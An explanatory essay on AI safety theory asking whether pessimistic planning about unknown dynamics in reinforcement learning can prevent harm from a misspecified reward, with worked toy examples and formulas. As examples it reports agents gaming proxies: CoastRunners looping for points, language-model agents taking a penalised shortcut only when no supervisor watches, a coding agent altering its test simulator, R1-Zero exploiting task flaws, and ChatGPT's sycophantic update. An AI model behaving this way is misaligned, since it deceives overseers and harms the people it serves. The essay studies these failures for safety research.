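# Whether hedging against unknown dynamics alone can prevent catastrophes from a misspecified objective

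## What does it mean to hedge against unknown dynamics, and what is a misspecified objective?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total score. The agent can fail because it has seen too little of the world to predict what its actions will do. It can also predict accurately but cause damage because its designers gave it a badly written score. Researchers have built agents that guard against misprediction by planning for the worst of the ways the world might respond. Whether this caution also limits the damage from a bad score is disputed.

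Doubters argue that an agent that understands its surroundings well can still do harm, because it has little reason to be cautious and will confidently pursue the wrong goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) trace catastrophic risk to "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". Others reply that most irreversible harms lie in situations the agent has never met, where it would still be cautious. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a strong version of this argument in a comment on michaelcohen's forum post *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). He wrote that, in some sense, avoiding existential catastrophe requires only that AI systems "don't do crazy high-impact things in new situations".

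### States, actions, dynamics and value

Most of this work uses the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of sequential choices. Take a robot vacuum cleaner that goes out once every evening. The *state* is everything about the flat that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's position, its battery charge and what lies on each floor. The *actions* are cleaning the living room or cleaning the cellar. The *dynamics*, or transitions, give the probability of each next state after an action. If the robot heads for the cellar, for instance, it clears the step at the door with some probability and otherwise gets stuck. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so earlier evenings make no further difference. The *reward* is a number for each time step, such as one point per gram of material the robot collects.

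A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. To compare policies we need one number for a whole future, and Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual one. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the expected sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s \,\right]$$

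Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first step, $r_1$ the reward for the second, and so on. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that sets how fast rewards lose weight with delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ten points tomorrow count as nine today, and four points every evening forever add up to $4/(1-0.9) = 40$. The quantity $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ now and following the policy from then on. Grand-Clément (2026) points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the hard part is the trade between reward now and the chance of ending up in a state from which good rewards are out of reach.

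### True reward, proxy reward and reward signal

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns one point for every gram it picks up. Its owner wants clean floors and undamaged belongings, and a score that fully captured this would be the *true reward*. The score the robot actually gets is a *proxy reward*. The two usually agree well enough, but if a family photograph has slipped off a table, the robot earns five points for sucking it up and the owner loses something they value. The objective is *misspecified* wherever the proxy and true reward differ like this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures the gap at each state and action as the proxy minus the true reward, and reserves the term "reward hacking" for cases where the proxy is far too high.

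Designers usually write proxies by hand or fit them to human judgments, which may be noisy or inconsistent. Marklund and colleagues think that human preferences are too complex for either method to capture exactly. In their example, a coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its proxy score depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent can therefore reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and keep passing the tests by altering the simulator. This improves its score but increases the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

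How the agent gets its reward also matters. In much of the theory, the designers give the agent its reward function in advance, as a formula. The robot can then score any evening it can simulate, including one in a cellar it has never entered. Other agents only observe a *reward signal*, a stream of numbers that arrives as they act, and have to work out what produces it. The signal can also be faulty. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, describes an agent that comes to prefer states where a sensor error produces a maximum reward reading but the true reward is small.

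A small problem in Grand-Clément shows that an agent's best guarantee can depend heavily on whether it sees its rewards. The problem has one state and two actions. One action always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent does not know which is which. If it never sees its rewards, its best strategy is to choose by coin toss at every step, which guarantees an expected value of 5 when $\gamma = 0.9$. If it does see them, it can toss the coin once and then always choose the action that gives 1, which guarantees an expected value of 9.5. This advantage disappears if it is also possible that both actions give 0.5, since the best guarantee is then 5 whether or not the agent sees its rewards.

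### Three forms of pessimism

An agent that does not know which model of the world is right can choose the policy whose worst case is best. This is *pessimism*, and in symbols it is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\; V^{\pi}_{m}$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of models that the agent still finds plausible and $V^{\pi}_{m}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if model $m$ is true. The minimum runs over models only. Within any one model the agent still averages over chance, so a pessimistic agent will happily take a gamble if it knows the odds and they are good. What it avoids is a gamble whose odds might be terrible for all it knows. The formula leaves open what goes into $\mathcal{M}$, and researchers have filled it in, or approximated it, in ways that behave quite differently once the reward is wrong.

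The *worst case over transitions* belongs to the theory of robust Markov decision processes, which goes back to work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes precise knowledge of the transition probabilities, and Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in a survey also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, present the robust version as the way to drop that assumption. Someone with a finite record of past transitions has only an estimate of the probabilities, and a policy that does well under the estimate may do badly under slightly different ones. So the designer collects every transition rule that fits the data into an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. The set might contain, for example, all rules whose probabilities lie within some margin of the estimate, with a wider margin where observations are few. The agent then solves

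$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\; R(\pi, P)$$

where $R(\pi, P)$ is the expected discounted return. Grand-Clément describes the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the transition rule that hurts it most. In the standard version the reward function is known and the adversary cannot touch it. If that function is a proxy, "hurts most" means the lowest proxy score.

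Suppose the robot has tried the cellar four times and cleared the step three times. It earns 10 points if it clears the step, 0 if it gets stuck, and a reliable 4 in the living room. Considering only tonight, the plain estimate of the cellar's value is $0.75 \times 10 = 7.5$, so the robot goes there. Now suppose that after four attempts, any success probability between 0.3 and 0.95 is still plausible. The cellar's worst-case value is then $0.3 \times 10 = 3$, so the robust robot stays in the living room.

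Some versions also let the adversary vary the rewards. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) do this in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* because simulators differ from real systems in both rewards and transitions. Their set of plausible rewards is a ball of chosen size around a nominal reward, so the adversary can move the reward only a limited distance from what the designers or the simulator specified.

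The *novelty penalty* comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot experiment. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give the reason for working this way: in clinical trials or online education the environment consists partly of people, and trial and error would happen to real patients and students. The difficulty is that a model fitted to old records goes wrong away from them. An action that nobody tried may look splendid just because no data contradict the model, and since the agent collects nothing new, nothing corrects the mistake. The remedy is to subtract a penalty from the estimated value. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes out the rule for an algorithm known as VI-LCB, which in slightly rearranged form is

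$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - b(s,a)$$

The sum is the expected value of the next state under the fitted model. The penalty $b(s,a)$ is larger when there is less data on that state and action, and is often proportional to one over the square root of the number of visits. Agents that are free to experiment often get a bonus for trying rarely visited actions. The algorithm in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) reverses this older method by subtracting the bonus instead of adding it. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the penalty serves to find poorly visited actions and rule them out.

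With a penalty of 12 divided by the square root of the number of visits, the cellar loses 6 points after four visits and the living room loses 0.6 after 400. That leaves the cellar at 1.5 and the living room at 3.4, so this robot stays upstairs too. But the two kinds of caution can disagree. Suppose a stuck robot still picks up 5 points' worth of dust around the step. The worst case over transitions for the cellar is then $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 5 = 6.5$, well above the living room's 4, so the robust robot goes down. The penalised robot values the cellar at $8.75 - 6 = 2.75$, below the living room's 3.4, and still stays upstairs. Its penalty depends only on how little data it has about the cellar, even when every plausible outcome there scores well.

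Real systems cannot count visits when states are as fine-grained as camera images, so they estimate the model's error instead. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) replace the reward $r$ with $r - \lambda u$, where $u(s,a)$ is the estimated error of the learned dynamics and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They prove that if $u$ is an upper bound on the error and $\lambda$ is set to match, the penalised return never exceeds the return the policy would earn in the real environment. Both returns use the same $r$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical way to get $u$, which is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. This disagreement reflects what the data leave unknown, not ordinary randomness. A rival method, MOReL, sets a hard threshold and ends the episode when it is crossed. MOPO's softer penalty allows the policy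 to take a few risky steps and return to familiar states.

The *Bayesian worst case over world-models* is the most general form. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the paper that michaelcohen's post announced, defines an idealised agent that starts with a large collection of world-models. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history of actions, observations and rewards. The agent gives each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. At every step, it ranks the models by probability and keeps the top ones until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across the models it kept. If four models have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.9, the agent keeps three of them, since the top two reach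 only 0.85. Raising $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, which may be a human or a trusted policy, and it tends to do so when the mentor looks likely to earn much more reward than the pessimistic plan guarantees.

Because these models predict reward, the worst case can include uncertainty about reward itself. For example, a new robot might have never been in the cellar and learn its score only from a counter. One of its three surviving models might predict that it will clear the step, clean the floor and earn nothing, because the counter does not register cellar dust. The pessimistic value of going down is then zero, even if all three models agree about where the robot will end up. A worst case over transitions with a known reward function cannot include that possibility.

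Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that avoids new kinds of failure without anyone having to list them, and they proved results to that effect for sufficiently pessimistic agents. They considered robust planning inadequate because it assumes that the agent already knows the transition probabilities roughly everywhere, which would require having observed every failure state it is supposed to avoid. Cohen (2023) later defended pessimism about what an agent does not know as a path to safe artificial agents in a doctoral thesis at Oxford.

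None of these methods was designed to correct a wrong objective. Robust planning and offline penalties were developed to handle limited data and imperfect simulators, and they treat the reward they are given as the correct objective. Cohen and Hutter's agent comes closest because it is uncertain about its future rewards, but it still measures success by the reward it observes.

### Familiar states and irreversible harm

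A state is *familiar* if the agent has enough data to predict the results of the actions it considers there, and *unfamiliar* otherwise. Familiarity is a matter of degree and depends on the action. The robot may be able to predict exactly what happens when it vacuums the hall, but not what happens if it tips the bookcase over. A state can also be familiar even if the agent has never visited it. Cohen and Hutter note that an agent in a complex environment hardly ever sees the same state twice, so a definition that required earlier visits would make nearly everything unfamiliar. The *data support*, the set of states and actions that occur in the training data, is therefore only a rough guide to familiarity. For this reason, Yu and colleagues made their penalty follow the model's estimated error, so two states outside the support can carry quite different penalties. What is familiar to an offline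 agent also depends on who collected its data. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes such an agent as inheriting its coverage, with no way to improve it and only pessimism to protect against its gaps.

An *irreversible harm* is a loss in true reward that no later action can make up for. A robot stuck on the cellar step loses an evening, but someone can lift it off in the morning. If the robot shreds a photograph, the photograph is gone in every state that can follow, and the best future still available to the owner is worse than it was. The proxy may not register this loss, and here it even records a gain because it is measured in grams.

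Not every irreversible harm is a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase, which is worse than having no robot but hardly catastrophic. They measure severity using two reference values. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, which is typically far lower, is what people would get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences, roughly a world without the improvements human activity has made. The further an agent's performance falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is.

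## Why would a cautious agent still pursue the wrong objective in familiar states?

The doubters' case concerns an agent that is cautious about its dynamics but takes its reward function as given. It runs in four steps:

1. In some familiar state, the proxy favours a harmful action over a harmless one.
2. The agent has so much data on both actions that its set of plausible models has shrunk almost to one.
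3. When the plausible models nearly coincide, an action's worst-case value is close to its expected value.
4. The agent therefore ranks the two actions as an ordinary maximiser of the proxy would, and takes the harmful one.

A cautious agent with plentiful data will maximise the proxy, and this follows mathematically. Most of the disagreement is about whether proxies really go wrong in familiar states, which is an empirical question.

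### How caution fades as data accumulate

The robot vacuum cleaner stayed out of the cellar because it had cleared the step only three times in four attempts, and a success probability of 0.3 was still plausible. After it clears the step 7,500 times in 10,000 attempts, two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range of about 0.741 to 0.759, so the cellar's worst-case value is 7.4 points and its expected value is 7.5. Both exceed the living room's 4, so the robust robot goes down every evening, just as a careless one would. If a box of family letters lies on its route, the extra attempts have only made the robot more confident that it will collect them.

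The same thing happens in any Markov decision process. Suppose the real transition rule $P^*$ is among the plausible ones, and every plausible rule $P$ gives each possible result of an action a probability within $\delta$ of the real one (for sets of next states as well as single ones). Let $R$ be the range of the proxy reward, its highest value minus its lowest. An error of $\delta$ at one step can shift the value of everything afterwards by at most $\delta R/(1-\gamma)$, and the error can recur at every later step. Adding these up gives, for every policy $\pi$,

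$$\left| V^{\pi}_{P} - V^{\pi}_{P^*} \right| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\,\delta R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

So the best proxy-maximising policy has a worst case within this distance of its real proxy value. The robust agent picks a policy whose worst case is at least as good, and therefore also falls short of the maximum proxy value by no more than this amount. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$ the bound is $90\delta$, which is loose but goes to zero with $\delta$. At $\delta = 0$ only one rule is left, so the minimum in the pessimistic formula is taken over that rule alone and the agent simply maximises the proxy. The true reward does not appear in this derivation, and more data on the dynamics cannot introduce it.

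Jiang and Xie prove a counterpart for agents that learn from fixed records. In their simplest case, which has one state, the learner picks the action with the highest lower confidence bound, the bottom of the range of average rewards consistent with the data. The chosen action's average reward falls short of any other action's by at most the amount by which the learner underestimates that other action. For sequential problems, they show that under some technical conditions the learner's shortfall against any policy the data cover shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of records and $C$ is larger when the data cover the comparison policy more thinly.

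In offline learning, this theorem is reassuring because it means that caution reduces performance only slightly once the data are good. But the comparison policy can be any covered policy, including one that scores well by doing damage. The theorem then guarantees that a pessimistic learner with enough data will score about as well on the proxy as the best exploit covered by its data. Steier notes that where data are plentiful, the estimate is close to the true value. "True value" here means the expected total of the reward the agent receives, so if that reward is a proxy, the agent has an accurate estimate of the wrong quantity.

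A designer could keep the plausible set from shrinking, for example by fixing its radius in advance. The agent would then stay cautious forever, but the imagined adversary would still choose transitions that lower the proxy score. This might block a harmful action whose proxy score drops under some of the rules in the set, but it would not block one that scores well under all of them.

### A factory with two outlets

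For example, an agent might decide each day how a factory disposes of its wastewater. "Filter" sends the water through a treatment unit and earns 1 point. "Bypass" sends it straight into the river and earns 2 points, because the proxy reward is output minus running costs and bypassing is cheaper. The true reward for a day of bypass is −8, because the discharge does lasting damage to the river. The plant itself starts every day in the same condition, so with a discount factor of 0.9, repeating an action forever is worth ten times its daily reward. The agent's novelty penalty subtracts $5/\sqrt{n}$ from the daily reward of an action with $n$ records.

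| Action | Records | Daily proxy reward | Daily penalty | Pessimistic value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 10 |
| Bypass | 10,000 | 2 | 0.05 | 19.5 | −80 |

The agent opens the bypass. Its estimate of the proxy value is only half a point too low, but 99.5 points above the true value. No one can repair the loss afterwards. If the owner stops the agent after one day and filters from then on, the true value is $-8 + 0.9 \times 10 = 1$, compared with 10 if the agent had never opened the bypass.

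Caution protects the river while bypass is rare in the records. With $n$ records of bypass, its pessimistic value is $10(2 - 5/\sqrt{n})$, which exceeds the filter's 9.5 only when $\sqrt{n} > 5/1.05$, or $n > 22.7$. The agent therefore filters at 22 records, where bypass is worth 9.34, and switches to bypass at 23, where it is worth 9.57. The penalty shrinks as records accumulate, whatever the condition of the river.

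Making the penalty stronger helps when one action has far more records than the other. Raising the 5 to 50, for example, moves the threshold from 23 records to 1,112. When both actions have 10,000 records, the penalties are equal and cancel, so no setting makes filter look better than bypass. If the agent can also shut the plant for a certain 0, a very strong penalty rules out filter before it rules out bypass. At a setting of 150, filter is worth −0.5 a day and bypass 0.5, so the agent prefers shutting down to filtering, but still chooses bypass. It stops polluting only when the setting is above 200, because it then shuts the plant.

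Caution can make the outcome worse. Suppose the factory installs a recycling loop that earns 2.2 points on both the proxy and the true reward, but the dataset has only nine records of it. An agent with no penalty values recycling at 22 and bypass at 20, so it recycles and does no harm. With the original penalty, recycling is worth only 5.3, so the cautious agent keeps polluting. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of offline learning, describes pessimism as holding the agent to states and actions that the dataset covers well. This is a safeguard if those actions are good, but in this factory the best-covered actions include the worst one.

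Planning for the worst case over transitions does not prevent this failure either, and the failure may occur even without the 10,000 records. If the plausible transition rules disagree only about what happens to the river, and the proxy does not score the river, then bypass has a worst-case value of 20 however little the agent knows.

### Do proxies go wrong where data are plentiful?

The factory example assumes that the designers wrote a reward that fails in the plant's everyday operation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes roughly the opposite, that a designer's proxy reward leads to good behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind and goes wrong in new ones. In its example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the reward fails when the robot encounters lava. This is a reasonable picture of a careful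 designer, who would watch the robot on grass and fix any bad behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* makes a related assumption, that the size of the reward error is limited by the disagreement among the agent's value estimates and among human annotators. In the factory, the error for bypass is 10 points a day, even though the value estimates would agree almost perfectly. If the annotators also judge by cost and never look at the river, they will agree too.

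OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case on the doubters' side, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon and knocked over the same three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

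The agent could hardly have kept circling unless it could predict the boat's motion and the targets' timing. DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, places the fault in the reward: the points for targets had changed the optimal policy to circling. Such rewards are meant to guide an agent toward the goal. They are safe if they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives each position a score and rewards the agent only for the discounted change in that score. The bonuses along any route then cancel except at its two ends, so going in circles earns nothing extra. CoastRunners instead gave points for each target every time it reappeared.

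In experiments published in 2022, researchers tested whether this problem gets better or worse as agents become more capable. They varied the agents' model size, action resolution, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than weaker ones. In some cases the true reward fell sharply once capability crossed a threshold, which makes the problem harder to anticipate.

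More recently, Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, adapted small grid puzzles so that a language model reads the grid as text and chooses moves. Each puzzle has an observed reward, which the agent sees, and a hidden reward, which tracks what the designers wanted. One puzzle is another boat race, with points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Çağatan and Zhao trained models of four sizes on the observed reward, sampling several attempts and reinforcing those that scored above the rest of their group. The models learned to step onto one arrow tile and back again repeatedly. At the two largest sizes (7 and 14 billion parameters), the observed reward settled at about 22 and the hidden reward ended near zero. Before training, the same models scored badly on both rewards without such a gap, so training on the observed reward produced the gap.

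This only partly fits the argument from familiar states. Çağatan and Zhao blame poor exploration, because the models found the back-and-forth trick at once and never sampled a full lap. The models therefore failed to learn about an alternative, rather than choosing badly with full knowledge. But learning about laps might not have changed much. A much larger model that did complete laps, without any training on the puzzle, earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. On those figures, racing and shuffling back and forth earn nearly the same proxy reward, so even an agent that understood the grid perfectly would have little incentive to race.

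Another of their puzzles is a closer match. A short path to the goal crosses a tile, and the agent loses points for stepping on it only when a supervisor is present, although the designers want the agent to avoid it either way. When the supervisor is absent, the shortcut is the best choice by the observed reward, and the trained models took it. The 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, in a run that had not fully converged. Two of the three 7-billion runs reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The hidden reward rose with model size, unlike in many of the 2022 experiments, but it was still below the observed reward. Prompts that urged the model to explore delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it.

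*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models that run code and edit files, rather than agents in toy grids. It compared two related DeepSeek models on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had been through reinforcement learning, exploited flaws in the tasks substantially more often than V3. This supports the idea that training on a reward makes models more likely to exploit its flaws, though two models are a small sample.

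None of these agents was pessimistic, so the cases don't test pessimism directly, but they do show that proxies sometimes fail under well-understood dynamics. They also suggest why a careful designer might miss the failure. OpenAI notes that most people understand the goal of CoastRunners as finishing the race. Someone playing to finish has no reason to circle in a lagoon, so the flaw appears when a player pursues the score for its own sake.

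### Have people already survived the familiar states?

Defenders of hedging can reasonably reply that a cautious agent that keeps to familiar states can do no worse than what has already happened. A state becomes familiar because people, or earlier systems under human supervision, have been there many times and recorded the results. On this view, if some action in that state led to catastrophe, it would have done so already.

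An agent does not have to reproduce the frequencies in its log. Suppose the factory's log contains 10,000 days of filtering and 23 of bypass, about 27 years of operation with less than one bypass a year, perhaps during severe storms. Those 23 records are just enough for the agent to switch to bypassing every day. Rarity is no protection under Jiang and Xie's bound. Bypass fills 1 in 436 of the records, so $C$ is 436 for the policy of always bypassing, and $n/C$ is 23 again. The switch depends on how many times the act occurs in the data, regardless of its share. A company that pooled the logs of fifty plants, each using its bypass once a year, would have 23 records in under six months.

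OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a rare act becoming common, in which OpenAI's models started to fill their answers with goblins and gremlins. A reward signal meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality scored answers with these creatures higher than answers without them in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. The models mentioned goblins more, some of their answers went back into the training data, and the habit grew. At one stage the nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its goblin mentions. A single goblin was no problem, but nobody had considered what would happen if the reward consistently favoured them.

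Bypassing once a year might harm the river's fish for a week, but bypassing every day could wipe them out. Thirty bypass days in a row would be unlike anything in the log, so the penalty should return if the agent's description of the state includes the condition of the river. But if the log records only pumps, valves and costs, the thirtieth day looks exactly like the 23 days on record. An agent can judge familiarity only by the variables it observes, and designers who left the river out of the reward may well have failed to measure it too.

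Survival is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it covers only the harms that somebody measured. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, all in a familiar setting of ordinary conversations with the product's usual users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed by weakening the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. Before the launch, the company's standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so a log of that trial would have shown satisfied users despite the problem. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no evaluation before release tracked sycophancy, and the company launched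 anyway. It began to withdraw the update within days, so the failure was reversible, at least for the product.

The objection does hold for one kind of harm, because an action that causes a catastrophe the first time anyone tries it cannot appear 23 times in a log. Whether most real catastrophes are like that is a separate question. Designers could also try training the agent only on records of safe behaviour, which would keep the bypass out of the data and leave the penalty in force. In the factory, however, someone would first have to notice that the operators' occasional use of the bypass was unsafe, and anyone who had noticed could have made the reward account for the river.

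## When does caution about dynamics prevent harm in unfamiliar states?

Defenders of hedging can concede everything about familiar states and still have an argument. Events that end a civilisation do not pile up in a log as uses of the factory's bypass did, so an agent that distrusts whatever it has little data on might leave such things alone, even if no one has told it what a catastrophe is. The argument from unfamiliar states runs as follows:

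1. A catastrophic action usually leads to states that nobody has recorded.
2. The agent has no data there, so it cannot rule out a bad result.
3. A pessimistic agent values an action by its worst plausible result.
4. Some familiar action has a better worst case, so the agent declines the catastrophic one.

Rohin Shah's comment on the agent of Cohen and Hutter supports the first step. He observes that arguments for AI risk typically involve a system doing "something unexpected and bad in a new situation". Even if this is right, the third step does not follow directly from the second. A "bad result" in the second step is one that is bad for people, but in the third step the agent looks for the plausible result with the lowest proxy score. The argument therefore works only if outcomes that are bad for people also score badly, or if the agent marks down unfamiliar outcomes whatever they score.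 Shah has the latter in mind, since he describes an agent that "assumes the worst" about the reward in new situations. An agent that is pessimistic only about transitions does not make that assumption about the reward.

### A solvent with unknown effects

Suppose the factory's owner has bricked up the bypass, so that filtering is the only familiar way to deal with the wastewater. Filtering still earns 1 point a day, or 10 in total. A supplier now offers a new solvent and guarantees the savings by contract, so the agent can be sure that using it earns 3 points a day. Nobody knows what the solvent does to the river. Under some plausible transition rules it breaks down harmlessly, and under others it kills everything downstream.

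An agent that plans for the worst case over transitions will use the solvent. Every plausible rule gives a proxy value of $3/(1-0.9) = 30$, so the minimum is also 30. The agent's plausible set includes the rule that kills the river, so the imagined adversary can pick it, but doing so does not lower the proxy score.

The same holds more generally. Suppose the state has a part $x$ that the proxy measures (the plant) and a part $y$ that it doesn't (the river). Suppose also that $x$ changes in the same way under every plausible rule, and that $y$ doesn't affect $x$. Then any policy that depends only on $x$ earns the same proxy total under every rule, and the agent gains nothing by also taking $y$ into account. Adding more and worse possibilities for $y$ doesn't change the calculation. The agent is hedging against uncertainty about its proxy total, and that uncertainty can be very small even when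 the agent knows almost nothing about what will happen to $y$.

*Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) gives an example of this kind of planning. Its algorithm counts as plausible every transition model that stays close to the fitted one on the recorded data. Since only that data restricts the models, their predictions may differ widely for an action that isn't in it. But the algorithm doesn't penalize these differences if a known reward function gives the same total reward under every model.

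Defenders may answer that a large disaster usually does reach the proxy. Dead customers buy nothing, and a ruined plant produces nothing. I.e., $y$ normally does influence $x$. Suppose the plant draws its own water from the river, and that under some plausible rules each day of solvent use has a chance $p$ of fouling the water and closing the plant for good. The solvent's value under such a rule is

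$$\frac{3}{1 - 0.9\,(1-p)}$$

which drops below the filter's 10 once $p$ exceeds 2/9, or about 22 percent. The robust agent then refuses the solvent. But if the highest plausible chance is 10 percent a day, the solvent is worth 15.8 in the worst case and the agent uses it, although in that case it can expect to lose the plant within about ten days. The feedback protects the river only as far as the river's death threatens future points.

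A novelty penalty handles the original solvent much better. The factory's penalty was $5/\sqrt{n}$ a day for an action with $n$ records, and a common convention treats an action with no records as if it had one. The solvent's pessimistic value is then $3 - 5 = -2$ a day, or −20 in total, so the agent keeps filtering. It would switch to the solvent after six recorded days of solvent use, when the solvent's pessimistic value reaches 9.6 and exceeds the filter's 9.5. Six days may be too short for anyone to notice the effect on the fish.

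Some methods that look like novelty penalties behave more like the robust agent. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that disagreement among learned models about the next state can be a poor guide to overestimated values, so they penalise disagreement about the next state's value instead. This makes sense for improving performance on a correct reward. But if the proxy ignores the river, models that disagree completely about the river will still assign the same value to the solvent, and the penalty will be zero. Their method would have to rely on a second safeguard, which ends a simulated future when the predicted next state looks too unlike the data and counts everything after that as zero. The solvent would then be worth 3 points in total, and the agent would filter.

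### What is left when the proxy is zero?

Setting the proxy to zero everywhere is the cleanest way to tell the two kinds of caution apart, because any preference that remains must come from the caution itself.

| Proxy | Action | Worst case over transitions | Value with novelty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Filter (10,000 records) | 10 | 9.5 |
| Ordinary | Solvent (no records) | 30 | −20 |
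| Zero | Filter (10,000 records) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Zero | Solvent (no records) | 0 | −50 |

With a zero proxy, every policy has a value of zero under every transition rule. The robust agent is indifferent between all its options, including filtering and using the solvent, so its behaviour depends on how the programmer breaks ties. A proxy of 0.001 points a day for the solvent would make it choose the solvent. The penalised agent still avoids the solvent, because only penalties now affect its choices. But it avoids only what is unfamiliar, so if the bypass were open and had 10,000 records, it would be indifferent between bypassing and filtering.

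Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind and run the test on real algorithms. Under some technical conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic offline learner approximately maximises whatever reward is in the data, subject to the constraint of staying within the data support in the long run. If the reward is zero, only the constraint remains. The constraint covers future steps, so the agent also avoids a recorded action that would later force it off the data.

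In the proof, this protection comes from doubt about the reward of unrecorded actions, and doubt about where those actions lead would not be enough. Li and colleagues require the learner to do nearly as well as any policy the data cover, under every reward function in a family at once. These functions all match the given reward on the data. Elsewhere they can take any value from $-R$ to 1, where a larger $R$ means more pessimism, so the learner has to treat the reward of an unrecorded action as possibly terrible.

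Li and colleagues include the algorithm in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* among the methods with the survival instinct, but they note that the original assumes a known reward function, and they analyse a version that learns the reward from data. By the argument above, the original is indifferent when its known reward is zero. In the altered version, one of the plausible models can assign the solvent a reward of $-R$, so the agent refuses. The two versions do the same minimisation and differ only in whether they treat the reward away from the data as uncertain.

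### How large a payoff defeats caution?

Even an agent that expects the worst from unfamiliar states may enter one if it is paid enough on the way in. Suppose a scrap dealer offers $B$ points, payable tonight, for the plant's treatment unit. No one knows how the plant would run without it, and the worst plausible result is that it earns nothing ever again. Selling is then worth $B$ to a pessimistic agent. Carrying on in a familiar job that pays $r$ per step is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent sells when

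$$B > \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent refuses any offer below 10 points. If the designers keep all rewards between 0 and 1, the dealer can't offer more than 1, and the agent refuses whenever $r > 1 - \gamma$. A patient agent meets this condition easily because it has more future reward to lose. The familiar job must give a reward of more than 0.1 per step at a discount factor of 0.9, but only more than 0.01 at 0.99.

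Designers can also make the worst case lower than zero. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, sort state-action pairs into known and unknown ones. In the agent's model, an unknown pair leads to an absorbing state called HALT, which pays $-\kappa$ at every step forever. Their formula still pays the ordinary reward for the unknown step itself, so the dealer's offer counts in full before the punishment starts. The price becomes

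$$B > \frac{r + \gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}$$

or 19 points if $\kappa = 1$. To resist an offer of 100 points, the agent needs a $\kappa$ of at least 10. In their main theorem Kidambi and colleagues set $\kappa$ to the largest reward possible in the problem. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the agent then turns down every such offer unless its familiar job pays less than −0.8 per step.

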